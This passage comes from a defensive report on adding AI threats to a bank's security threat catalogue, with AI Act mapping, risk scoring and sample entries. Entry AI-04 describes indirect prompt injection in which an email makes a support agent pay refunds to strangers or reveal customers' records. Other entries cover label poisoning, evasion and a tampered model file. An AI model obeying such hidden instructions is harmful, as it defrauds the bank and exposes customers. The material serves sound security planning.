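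When something does differ, a sub-entry is enough if the existing heading still describes the event correctly. It keeps the catalogue compact and preserves the link to BSI's list. If an assessor would never look under that heading, the threat needs a new entry.

| Candidate threat | Nearest BSI entry | What differs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the data centre | Fire | Nothing | Add the model's servers to the asset list |
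| Flaw in the software that runs the agent | Software vulnerabilities (G 0.28) | Nothing | Widen with an example |
| Poisoned fraud labels | Manipulation of information (G 0.22) | Asset, route and control | Sub-entry |
| Tampered model file | Manipulation of hardware or software (G 0.21) | Asset and part of the control | Sub-entry |
| Evasion of the fraud model | None close | Asset, route and control | New entry |
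| Indirect prompt injection | Replay of messages (G 0.43) | Asset, route and control | New entry |

The tampered model file is the most borderline case, but it justifies a sub-entry because it needs an additional control. Reviewing code won't reveal a change to the model's parameters, so the bank has to compare the model's scores with those of the approved version. The quick test of replacing the model with an ordinary program would leave this threat out, because an attacker who can overwrite the model file could overwrite an ordinary program just as well.

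### The legal check

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical measures must address five things where appropriate (European Commission, *Article 15*).

| Term in Article 15(5) | Meaning in the Act | Corresponding catalogue threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate the training data | Data poisoning, including backdoors planted through data |
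| Model poisoning | Attacks on pre-trained components used in training | Model manipulation, in part |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Evasion, arguably also prompt injection |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined further | Model extraction, attacks that reveal training data, disclosure through outputs |
| Model flaws | Not defined further | Failures or malfunctions |

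The match with model manipulation is only partial because a file swapped after training is not a component used in training. This gap matters little in practice because the same paragraph also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The Act's recital on cybersecurity, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that attackers can exploit the underlying IT as well as the model and its data, so a team can't meet the duty with its new AI entries alone.

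These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. An organisation with an older system should therefore include "significant change in design" among the events that trigger a review.

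The bank's card-fraud model is probably not high-risk. Slides from the Bank of Finland list two high-risk uses in finance: pricing life and health insurance, and assessing people's creditworthiness. The second excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that this exception depends on fraud detection being the main intended purpose. If the bank started using fraud scores to set credit limits, it would have to check again whether the exception applies. The support agent is not on the Finnish list either, but a lawyer should compare it with the rest of Annex III.

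Even so, the five terms are a useful minimum list, and recording them in the references field takes little effort. Article 15(4) also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The card-fraud model could easily develop one. When it blocks a payment, the customer has nothing to dispute, so the bank gets no report that would correct a mistake. If the bank labels every blocked payment as fraud, the next model will be trained to repeat the current model's errors. This belongs under "failures or malfunctions" because no attack is involved.

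### The supporting standards

Four documents can help, but their status differs.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity measures for Article 15(5) | Draft from May 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers under the AI Act | Published in 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI systems of all kinds | Adopted in December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI systems | Published in October 2026 |

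The draft standard *prEN 18282* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is the closest to a threat catalogue. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five terms. It also has a section on generative models and defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15 mentions by name. The public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July, and a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development. The draft carries a warning that it may change without notice, so an entry should cite it as "draft, May 2026".

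The definitions in the CEN and CENELEC draft don't always match those in other taxonomies. Its definition of data poisoning, for example, includes the manipulation of data that a system retrieves while in use. A team with a separate entry for poisoned document stores should therefore link that entry to the draft's data poisoning section.

EN 18286 is the first published standard that supports the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so it is more useful for assigning responsibilities than for describing attacks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a standard creates a presumption that a provider meets the corresponding legal requirements only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and submitted a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal. A team should look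 for that reference before writing "compliant with Article 15".

Although the ETSI standard lists the AI Act only as background reading, it is finished and has the most practical advice on keeping records and repeating tests.

### A template for entries

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Identifier and title | A permanent number with the organisation's own prefix, and a title that describes the event |
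| Parent | The existing entry it belongs under, or "none" |
| What happens | Two or three sentences that a non-specialist can follow |
| Assets | Names taken from the inventory |
| Stage | Stages from one lifecycle scheme |
| Preconditions | What the attacker needs, and what must be true of the system |
| Harm | The security property, and who loses what |
| Detection | Signs that somebody can look for |
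| Controls | Measures to prevent the attack, respond to it, resolve the damage and limit the loss |
| References | Links with their edition and fit, evidence and the date of the search |
| Rating | Likelihood and severity |
| Owner and review | One responsible person, and the events that call for a review |

An organisation should use its own prefix for new entries because BSI may later assign G 0.48 to something else. It should also never reuse a retired entry's number, or old risk assessments will point to the wrong threat.

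The controls field follows Article 15's list of measures, except that detection has its own field and "limit" replaces "control". CEN and CENELEC define a control as a measure that contains the consequences of an attack over time, but most security teams use the word for any protective measure.

The harm field should mention people as well as systems. ENISA noted in 2020 that under EU data protection law, security measures protect individuals' rights, not just information. "Loss of confidentiality" is a correct description of a leaked email, but "a stranger learns that a customer pays a debt adviser" helps an assessor much more.

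### Four entries for the bank

The bank and all four entries are invented. The rating fields are blank, and the references use the same labels for fit as the crosswalk.

| Field | AI-01: Fraudsters poison the fraud labels |
|---|---|
| Parent | G 0.22, manipulation of information |
| What happens | Fraudsters make many small payments to a shop they control and never dispute them. The model learns to treat the shop as safe, and they then charge stolen cards there. |
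| Assets | Customer reports, labelling rule, training data, card-fraud model |
| Stage | Data ingestion, data pre-processing, model training |
| Preconditions | The fraudsters have accounts at the bank and control a shop. The bank counts undisputed payments as genuine. They need no access to the bank's systems. |
| Harm | Integrity. Cardholders find payments they never made, and the bank has to refund them. |
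| Detection | A group of new accounts pays mostly at one shop. The shop's risk score drops sharply after retraining. The new model misses fraud that investigators have confirmed. |
| Controls | Prevent: count each account only once per shop. Respond: return to last month's model. Resolve: remove the suspicious payments and retrain. Limit: cap payments at newly registered shops, whatever the score. |
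| References | ENISA 2020, "Data poisoning" (broader). NISTAML.013 (broader). ATLAS AML.T0020 (broader). CWE (absent). AI Act, Article 15(5), data poisoning. Evidence: seen in practice in spam filtering; search for payment cases still to do. |
| Rating | |
| Owner and review | Head of fraud analytics. Review when the labelling rule or the source of reports changes. |

Counting each account only once makes the attack much harder. Suppose the model blocks any shop where customers dispute more than 10 per cent of payments. The fraudsters' shop has had 50 payments from 50 different accounts, and cardholders disputed 40 of them, or 80 per cent. With 950 further payments of one euro each, the share falls to 40 out of 1,000, or 4 per cent. The fraudsters lose only the card fees, because the money goes to their own shop. If each account counts once, another 20 accounts reduce the share only to 57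 per cent (40 out of 70). The fraudsters would need 350 more accounts to reach 10 per cent, and the bank checks the identity of everyone who opens one.

The crosswalk marks the links to NIST and ATLAS as exact for the general data poisoning threat, but they are "broader" here because poisoned labels are only one form of data poisoning. A team that writes a sub-entry has to reassess the fit of each link instead of copying it from the parent threat.

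| Field | AI-02: Thieves shape payments to get past the fraud model |
|---|---|
| Parent | None |
| What happens | A thief with stolen card details tries different amounts, times and shops, then keeps to the patterns that the model approves. |
| Assets | Card-fraud model, score above which the bank blocks a payment |
| Stage | Model deployment |
| Preconditions | The thief has stolen card details and can see whether a payment succeeds. Knowledge of the model helps but isn't necessary. |
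| Harm | Integrity. The bank approves fraudulent payments. If it responds by lowering the blocking score, it also stops honest customers at the till. |
| Detection | Several small payments precede a large one. Many cards show the same unusual pattern. Customers report fraud on payments with low risk scores. |
| Controls | Prevent: train on examples of such payments and give no reason for a refusal. Respond: block a card after repeated test payments. Resolve: add confirmed cases to the next retraining. Limit: ask customers to confirm large payments, whatever the score. |
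| References | ENISA 2021, "Evasion" (overlaps). NISTAML.022 (broader). ATLAS AML.T0015 (broader). CWE-1039 (broader). AI Act, Article 15(5), model evasion. Evidence: seen in practice in phishing detection and face recognition; search for payment cases still to do. |
| Rating | |
| Owner and review | Head of card operations. Review when the blocking score or the refusal message changes. |

In 2021, ENISA defined evasion as making small changes to an input. CEN and CENELEC define an "adversarial example" in the same narrow way, but their definition of "model evasion" covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. "Model evasion" is the better reference for this entry because the narrower definitions don't cover a thief who splits a 900-euro purchase into nine payments of 100 euros.

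The signs of an attack in both entries can also have innocent causes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that non-adversarial factors can change a model's outputs in unintended ways. In December, for example, many customers buy presents from shops they have never used, so the model may make more mistakes without anyone trying to fool it. The bank should compare the figures with the previous December's before looking for an attacker.

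| Field | AI-03: Somebody tampers with the fraud-model file |
|---|---|
| Parent | G 0.21, manipulation of hardware or software |
| What happens | After training, somebody edits or replaces the approved model file so that the model lets certain payments through. |
| Assets | Model file, parameters, record of checksums |
| Stage | Model deployment, model maintenance |
| Preconditions | The attacker can write to the file store or the release system, as an insider or with stolen credentials. |
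| Harm | Integrity, and availability if the file no longer works. The bank approves payments that it would otherwise have blocked. |
| Detection | The file's checksum differs from the one recorded after training. The model in use scores a fixed set of test payments differently from the approved model. |
| Controls | Prevent: restrict write access and require two people for each release. Respond: switch to the last verified file. Resolve: close the route the attacker used and replace stolen credentials. Limit: keep some blocking rules outside the model. |
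| References | ENISA 2020, "Model poisoning" (broader). NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 (broader). ATLAS AML.T0018 (broader). CWE-494 (narrower). AI Act, Article 15(5), model poisoning (overlaps). Evidence: criminals have used model files to spread malware; secretly altered decisions shown only in experiments. |
| Rating | |
| Owner and review | Head of IT operations. Review when the file store, the release process or the people with write access change. |

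ETSI requires developers to publish checksums for model components that they pass on to others. The bank trains this model itself, so it has to record its own checksums and store them where nobody who can overwrite the model file can change them. A checksum would not reveal tampering during training, because the bank would be recording the checksum of an already altered file. The test payments might reveal it, but only if they include the kind of payment the attacker wants to get through.

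| Field | AI-04: An email gives the support agent hidden instructions |
|---|---|
| Parent | None |
| What happens | An email contains text that the agent follows as an instruction, for example to pay a refund into a stranger's account or to reveal another customer's details. |
| Assets | Incoming email, standing instructions, refund tool, customer records, saved notes |
| Stage | Model deployment |
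| Preconditions | Anyone can email the agent. It can pay refunds of up to 50 euros without approval and can open customer records. |
| Harm | Integrity and confidentiality. The bank pays refunds it doesn't owe, and strangers may learn about customers' finances. |
| Detection | A refund has no matching charge or goes to a new account. The agent opens records that have nothing to do with the sender. |
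| Controls | Prevent: let the agent open only the verified sender's records, and let the tool refund only an existing charge to the account that paid it. Respond: switch off the refund tool. Resolve: reverse refunds and delete saved notes that came from the email. Limit: set a daily total for refunds without approval. |
| References | NIST, indirect prompt injection (broader). ATLAS AML.T0051 (broader). OWASP language-model list 2026, no. 1 (broader). CWE-1427 (doubtful, since the text comes from a third party). CEN-CENELEC draft, May 2026, indirect prompt injection (broader). Evidence: seen in practice. |
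| Rating | |
| Owner and review | Head of customer service. Review when the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit or a new model. |

The program behind the refund tool should enforce these limits, because an instruction to the model might fail. A limit of 50 euros per refund is not enough alone, since an attacker who sends 1,000 emails overnight could still obtain up to 50,000 euros. With a daily limit of 2,000 euros, the tool stops after 40 such refunds, and an employee handles the rest in the morning. Honest customers may then wait a day for their money, and the head of customer service has to weigh that delay against the possible loss.

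Besides these four, the bank needs entries for confidentiality attacks, the failed reporting form and the feedback loop, among others.

### Keeping entries current

The owner of an entry should be somebody who can change its controls. If the security team owns all the entries, it will hear about a higher refund limit only after customer service has made the change. The security team can still edit the text and keep the numbering consistent.

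Most review triggers follow from the preconditions. One precondition of AI-04 is that the agent can pay up to 50 euros without approval, so the team should review the entry if that limit changes. If the agent also gains permission to change customers' addresses, the harm field is immediately out of date, because an attacker could have a new bank card sent elsewhere.

ETSI requires organisations to deal with the security risks of every new setting or configuration option. It also recommends regular reviews of the threats and new security tests after a major update, as if the model were a new one. For the bank, an annual review of every entry seems reasonable, with additional reviews after these events:

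- An incident or near miss at the bank, or a public case that closely resembles one of its systems.
- A new data source, tool, permission or supplier.
- A new edition of a taxonomy that the entry refers to.
- A change in the law or in the status of a supporting standard.

Rereading every entry at each monthly retraining is impractical, but the bank can automate the checks in the detection fields and run them before each new model goes into service. If a check fails, the owner reviews the entry, and the old model stays in use.

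Supplier updates are harder to handle because the support agent's model can change without any action by the bank. ETSI recommends that developers help customers prepare, for instance with preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on a known version for a while. The bank should require both in its contract, along with advance notice of changes.

The records behind an entry need maintenance too. ETSI requires developers who train on public data to document where they obtained it. At a minimum, the record should give the source and the time of collection, so that developers can later check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. The same practice would help the bank, although its data are private. If the bank records the report number, account and date with each label, staff can find and remove the labels that came from a fraudulent group of accounts. Otherwise,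 they would have to discard the whole month's data.

### Sharing entries in machine-readable form

A spreadsheet is enough for a bank that keeps 15 entries for its own use. A common format helps when the bank wants to exchange entries with other banks or load them into its security software. ENISA argued in 2020 that threats involving several parties call for shared models and taxonomies.

STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression, is a standard format for threat information from the standards organisation OASIS. It represents each item as an object with named properties and connects objects through relationships. MISP is an open-source platform on which organisations exchange such information. It has its own format for catalogues, called galaxies, in which each entry is a cluster. The main fields of the template translate as follows:

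| Template field | STIX 2.1 | MISP galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique ID, with the bank's own number as an external reference | A unique ID, with the bank's own number as additional information |
| Title and description | Name and description of an "attack pattern" object | Value and description of a cluster |
| Controls | "Course of action" objects with a "mitigates" relationship | Related clusters |
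| References | External references | References in the cluster's additional information |
| Stage, preconditions, detection | No dedicated properties, so the bank has to define an extension | Additional information, under names the bank chooses |

MITRE publishes ATT&CK and ATLAS in STIX, and MISP includes galaxies for both, so the bank can link AI-04 to the existing object for prompt injection instead of describing the technique again. STIX also records when an object last changed and can mark it as revoked, which lets recipients replace an old version automatically.

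Extensions work only if the recipient knows what they mean. A program that doesn't recognise the bank's "preconditions" property will probably ignore it, so the recipient loses one of the most useful parts of the entry. Banks that want to exchange entries should agree on the names of these properties first, or repeat the essential information in the description.

Accidents fit poorly in STIX because its attack pattern type describes what an adversary does. The bank could record the failed reporting form as an attack pattern, but recipients would look for an attacker who doesn't exist. A MISP galaxy is more flexible because the bank can define one for threats of every kind.

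Before sharing an entry, the bank should remove anything that would help an attacker, such as the 50-euro limit and the rule that undisputed payments count as genuine. The general description of the attack, the signs to look for and most of the controls remain useful without these details. Both formats also let the sender mark how widely the recipient may share an entry.

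## How can the likelihood and severity of AI threats be rated?

A team can rate attacks on AI as it rates other threats, by estimating how often they will cause harm and how much. But for most of these attacks nobody knows how often attackers try, so a single number or a label such as "unlikely" would imply more certainty than the team has. A range is more accurate, and it is often enough to decide whether a control is worth its cost.

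### Matrices and CVSS scores

A likelihood-by-impact matrix combines two estimates into one label. OWASP's Risk Rating method for web applications is a typical example. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, describe a version in which the assessor scores 15 factors from 1 to 10. Eight concern likelihood, such as the attackers' motivation and the ease of the attack, and seven concern impact, such as lost confidentiality and financial damage. The assessor averages them into one score for likelihood and one for impact, each low (below 3), medium (3 to just under 6) or high (6 and above), and looks up the label:

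| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

A small difference in scores can change the label at the edge of a band. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's scores give one attack that extracts data from language models a likelihood of 6.4 and an impact of 5.9, and another a likelihood of 6.1 and an impact of 6.2. The product of likelihood and impact is almost the same for both, but the first is rated "High" and the second "Critical".

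The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a single flaw from 0 to 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) gives the labels as Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above), and describes version 3 as still the most widely used. In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

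exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0, 0.22 or 0.56. In the payroll example, an outsider can reach the search box over the internet (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), and it needs neither an account (0.85) nor another user's help (0.85). Exploitability is therefore about 3.9. The attacker can read everything but change nothing, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The total is 7.5, which is rated High.

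The firm would get the same base score whether it had ten employees or ten thousand, because the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), from FIRST, the international forum that maintains CVSS, defines the base metrics as constant across user environments. According to the American vulnerability database NVD, CVSS does not measure risk. To get closer to risk, an organisation has to add the optional Threat and Environmental metrics, which the CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends.

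### Where AI strains these methods

The payroll attack works every time until the vendor fixes the search box, but an instruction hidden in an email may fail 49 times and work the fiftieth. CVSS has no factor for how often an attack fails or how many emails an attacker can send. It rates attack complexity only as "low" or "high". For example, an assessor might score the flaw behind AI-04, the bank's entry on hidden instructions to its support agent, with a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. The base score would be 8.2 if the assessor rated the attack's complexity as low, but 6.5 if the assessor treated frequent failure as complexity and rated it high.

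The same attack can also do different amounts of harm to different systems. A hidden instruction can achieve little against a chatbot that only gives a branch's opening hours, but it could make the bank's agent pay refunds or open customer records. Environmental metrics capture part of this difference by letting an organisation give more weight to confidentiality, for instance. But they don't convert a loss of integrity into euros, and a corrupted fraud score could cost the bank fifty euros or several hundred thousand. The bank should therefore rate each threat separately for each system it affects.

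Finally, a rating needs some idea of frequency, and ENISA's annual reports don't give one for attacks on AI.

### Fifty-six attacks under four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether standard scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types: jailbreaks that use inside knowledge of the model, jailbreaks that don't, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, inference about training data, and poisoning or backdoors. They rated the attacks with CVSS 3.1, OWASP's Risk Rating, DREAD (an older Microsoft method that averages five scores), and SSVC (a decision tree that indicates how urgently a supplier should act).

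To save time, they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity score every factor, averaged the answers and reviewed the reasoning themselves. Their published lists contain these results:

| System | Possible results | Results for the 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 1 to 10 | 5.6 to 8.0 |
| CVSS 3.1 | 0 to 10 | 5.3 to 9.3 (22 Medium, 32 High, 2 Critical) |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Note to Critical | 13 Medium, 29 High, 14 Critical |
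| SSVC | Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle, Immediate | 1 Defer, 8 Scheduled, 47 Immediate |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that these systems are inadequate for rating attacks on language models because many of their factors barely vary from one attack to another. For example, 55 of the 56 attacks have the CVSS attack vector "network". In five of the seven attack types, the standard deviation of DREAD's damage score is less than 10 per cent of its average.

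The SSVC results support this conclusion best, since a supplier with 47 "immediate" problems still doesn't know where to start. The CVSS results are less convincing. Prompt injection attacks alone range from 5.9 to 9.3, so the final scores vary more than the individual factors suggest. Similar scores within a type may be correct, because similar attacks can be about equally severe. The study has no comparison group of ordinary software flaws, so it can't show that CVSS is worse at distinguishing between attacks on AI than between ordinary flaws.

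The scoring method also has problems. Averaging three answers tends to pull scores towards the middle. In a test on nine known vulnerabilities, the method reproduced all the official CVSS factors for seven, but all the SSVC factors for only one. Four of the 56 CVSS scores don't follow from the factors printed beside them. For instance, four jailbreaks have identical factors, but three score 7.5 and one scores 7.1.

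A team can cite the study as evidence that these scoring systems are a poor way to rank attacks on language models. The study doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, because nobody compared them with actual harm.

### AIVSS: a score for agents

OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents, called AIVSS. It combines a CVSS 4.0 base score, a score for ten properties that can make an agent more dangerous, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing controls. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. In mid-2026, the security vendor Spektion described AIVSS as early-stage and still at version 0.8.

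*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies an earlier version, 0.5, to 48 threats against a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. The formula was:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agent score) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor was 1, and the threat multiplier was 0.97 because the researchers evaluated proofs of concept rather than attacks seen in production. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one version of the system.

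Averaging can make the combined score lower than the CVSS score alone, even though the agent's extra powers should make the flaw more dangerous. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 and an agent score of 4.1 gets (8.9 + 4.1) / 2 × 0.97, or 6.3. In version 0.8, OWASP presents the formula as an amplification of the base score, so a team should not compare scores from the two versions. OWASP also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which the steps need not be equal. The difference between 2 and 4 may not mean the same as the difference between 6 and 8, which makes any average of such scores questionable.

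The payment study shows that a team can use AIVSS on a real design. It doesn't test whether high-scoring threats cause more harm than low-scoring ones. The bank could try AIVSS on its support agent and record the version with the score. AIVSS isn't meant for the card-fraud model, which is not an agent.

### Rating the poisoned fraud labels

In AI-01, fraudsters teach the bank's model to trust a shop they control. The bank's staff think somebody might try this between once in 20 years and once in two years, or 0.05 to 0.5 times a year. They put the chance of success at 20 per cent and the loss at 400,000 euros. The expected annual loss is attempts per year × chance of success × loss:

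- **Low estimate:** 0.05 × 0.2 × 400,000 = 4,000 euros
- **High estimate:** 0.5 × 0.2 × 400,000 = 40,000 euros

The whole tenfold range comes from the attempt rate. Errors in the other two numbers would matter much less. If the chance of success were anywhere from 15 to 25 per cent, the highest result would be only about 1.7 times the lowest, and a loss anywhere from 300,000 to 500,000 euros would give the same ratio. The bank can also improve its estimate of the chance of success by staging the attack on a copy of the model, and its estimate of the loss by studying past fraud cases, but no test of its own systems can show how many fraudsters will think of the attack.

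The bank can still use the range to make some decisions. Suppose a control would halve the chance that an attempt succeeds, saving 2,000 to 20,000 euros a year. The control is worth buying at 1,000 euros a year, which is below even the low estimate, and too expensive at 30,000, which is above even the high one. The bank needs a better estimate of the attempt rate only if the price falls within the range of savings, for example at 10,000 euros a year.

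An expected loss is an average over many years. In most years the bank would lose nothing, but once every 10 to 100 years it would lose 400,000 euros. The entry should give likelihood and severity separately, because a small bank might not survive a loss that a large one could easily absorb.

### Rating the hidden instructions

For AI-04, the bank tests a copy of its support agent and finds that 2 per cent of malicious emails succeed. An attacker can send many emails, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, this chance is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n emails, or about 18 per cent for 10 emails and 87 per cent for 100.

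Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next. It can fail in several ways:

- **The attacker repeats one text.** If 2 per cent of texts always work and the rest never do, sending the same text 100 times leaves the chance at 2 per cent.
- **The attacker learns.** If the success rate rises to 4 per cent after the first 50 emails, the chance over 100 is about 95 per cent.
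- **The bank reacts.** If staff notice the attack and switch off the refund tool after 10 emails, the chance stays at about 18 per cent.
- **The supplier changes the model.** An update can make all later attempts easier or harder at once, so the bank has to repeat the test.

The 2 per cent is uncertain. If it comes from two successes in 100 test emails, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard range for the true rate, runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could then be from 22 to more than 99 per cent. With 20 successes in 1,000 test emails, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one success to between 71 and 96 per cent. Software can send the emails, so the larger test is worth running.

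This threat has a high likelihood, but the bank's financial loss would be limited. One hundred emails would produce two successful refunds on average, worth at most 100 euros, and the daily limit caps the loss at 2,000 euros. Disclosing a customer's records would be more serious and needs its own severity rating.

### What incident databases can contribute

Public databases of AI incidents are a possible source for attempt rates, but their counts differ widely. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards that could have led to harm. The counts differ partly because volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database and editors check them, whereas the OECD uses language models to sort news stories and may count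 one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

A raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. American regulators recorded 537 relevant incidents with self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. That increase alone doesn't mean the cars became more dangerous, because the industry's mileage estimate also roughly doubled between mid-2024 and May 2025. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI use to set against counts of attacks on AI.

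An incident must also pass six steps to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and disclose it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each step passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

These biases can raise or lower incident counts. Public attention can inflate these counts, as it can ENISA's, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that incidents may attract less coverage once they become routine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) also finds that 46.9 per cent of incidents in another database, AIAAIC, come from the United States, so a low count for Germany is weak evidence about the risk to German banks.

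Deliberate attacks are especially hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish a trend for cyberattacks but had to label it "unclassifiable", because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. New legal duties to report incidents may not help much. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, but authorities don't have to combine or publish them.

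The databases still show that a kind of attack happens, what it looks like and how much damage it can do. They can also help a team decide which entries to rate first. 7ASecurity's *OWASP AI Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP used incident data for its language-model list for the first time this year. But a team can't convert a threat's rank on a list like this into a number of attacks per year.

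An organisation's own records are a better source for that. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends near-miss logs, which record failures that somebody caught before they did harm. If the bank logs every email in which it finds hidden instructions, including those the agent ignored, and counts 25 in three months, it can expect about 100 a year. This is a minimum, because the log omits attempts that nobody recognised.

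### Recording the uncertainty

Every rating should consist of a range, its source and a date. The source shows how far to trust the range, and Mengesha and colleagues offer a suitable order of preference: direct measurement, then estimates pieced together from partial data, then expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the team should write "unknown" for the likelihood and rate only the severity.

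If the organisation's matrix accepts only one label, the team should look up both ends of the range. When both lead to the same decision, the uncertainty doesn't matter. When they don't, the owner of the entry should either obtain better data or explain the choice. The bank's two ratings could read as follows:

| Rating | AI-01: poisoned fraud labels | AI-04: hidden instructions in email |
|---|---|---|
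| Likelihood | 0.01 to 0.1 successful attacks a year | 71 to 96 per cent chance of at least one success a year, assuming 100 independent attempts |
| Severity | About 400,000 euros per successful attack | Up to 2,000 euros a day in refunds with the daily limit; disclosure of customer records rated separately |
| Source | Attempt rate: judgement of fraud staff. Chance of success: test on a copy of the model. Loss: past fraud cases. | Success rate: 20 of 1,000 test emails. Attempts: three months of logs, probably too low. |
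| Date | December 2026 | December 2026; repeat the test when the supplier changes the model |

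## Do threat catalogues improve security, and what do critics say?

Nobody appears to have measured whether adding AI entries to a threat catalogue reduces incidents. The closest evidence is a small 2014 experiment on air traffic control, in which security experts with a catalogue produced much better risk assessments than experts without one. The experiment did not measure whether the better assessments reduced incidents.

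### The air traffic experiment

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with air traffic management professionals. According to Labunets's doctoral thesis, it took place in May 2014 with 15 people from Italian companies. They spent two days assessing the risks of a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the airport through cameras instead of windows. After training from an expert, they each worked alone using the same assessment method, SecRAM.

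Five participants had a catalogue of 32 threats from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Another five had an older edition of BSI's catalogue, with 621 threats and about 2,500 pages, and the remaining five had none. Independent industry experts marked each person's threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A mark of 4 required threats specific to the control tower, so copying out the whole list was not enough to score well.

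Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, give these average marks:

| Group | People | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts without a catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Non-experts with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The experts with a catalogue did better on both threats (p = 0.02) and controls (p = 0.03), and chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. One outstanding person can't explain the result, because even if one of the four scored a perfect 5 for threats, the other three would still average about 3.8. But the groups were very small, and SecRAM normally comes with catalogues, so the experts without one lacked part of their method.

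De Gramatica and colleagues reported that non-experts with a catalogue matched experts without one, but Labunets and colleagues called this comparison inconclusive in their 2023 analysis. They treated two groups as equivalent if their true averages differed by no more than 0.7 points. The observed gap was 0.3, but the sample was too small to rule out a true gap of more than 0.7. The experiment also had no group of non-experts without a catalogue, so it can't show how much the catalogue helped them. The result therefore isn't proof that a good catalogue can replace a security expert.

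The longer catalogue did not produce visibly better work. In *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015) gave the same two catalogues to 18 master's students working in pairs. The average marks for threats were 3.33 with the short catalogue and 3.08 with BSI's, too small a difference to mean much with nine pairs. The students found the short one more useful. Several professionals also liked having the controls listed with each threat, and one said that "finding the controls was really a mechanical task". This supports putting threats and their controls in the same entry.

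Evidence from related work is less encouraging. Labunets and colleagues cite a 2015 study of security patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. Designers in the study who used them did not produce more secure software than those who didn't.

### Tests of AI threat lists

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tried three methods for finding AI threats on a real system at a German company. The system reads customers' emails and attachments and uses language models to write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list of ten language-model risks, nine of which applied to the system.

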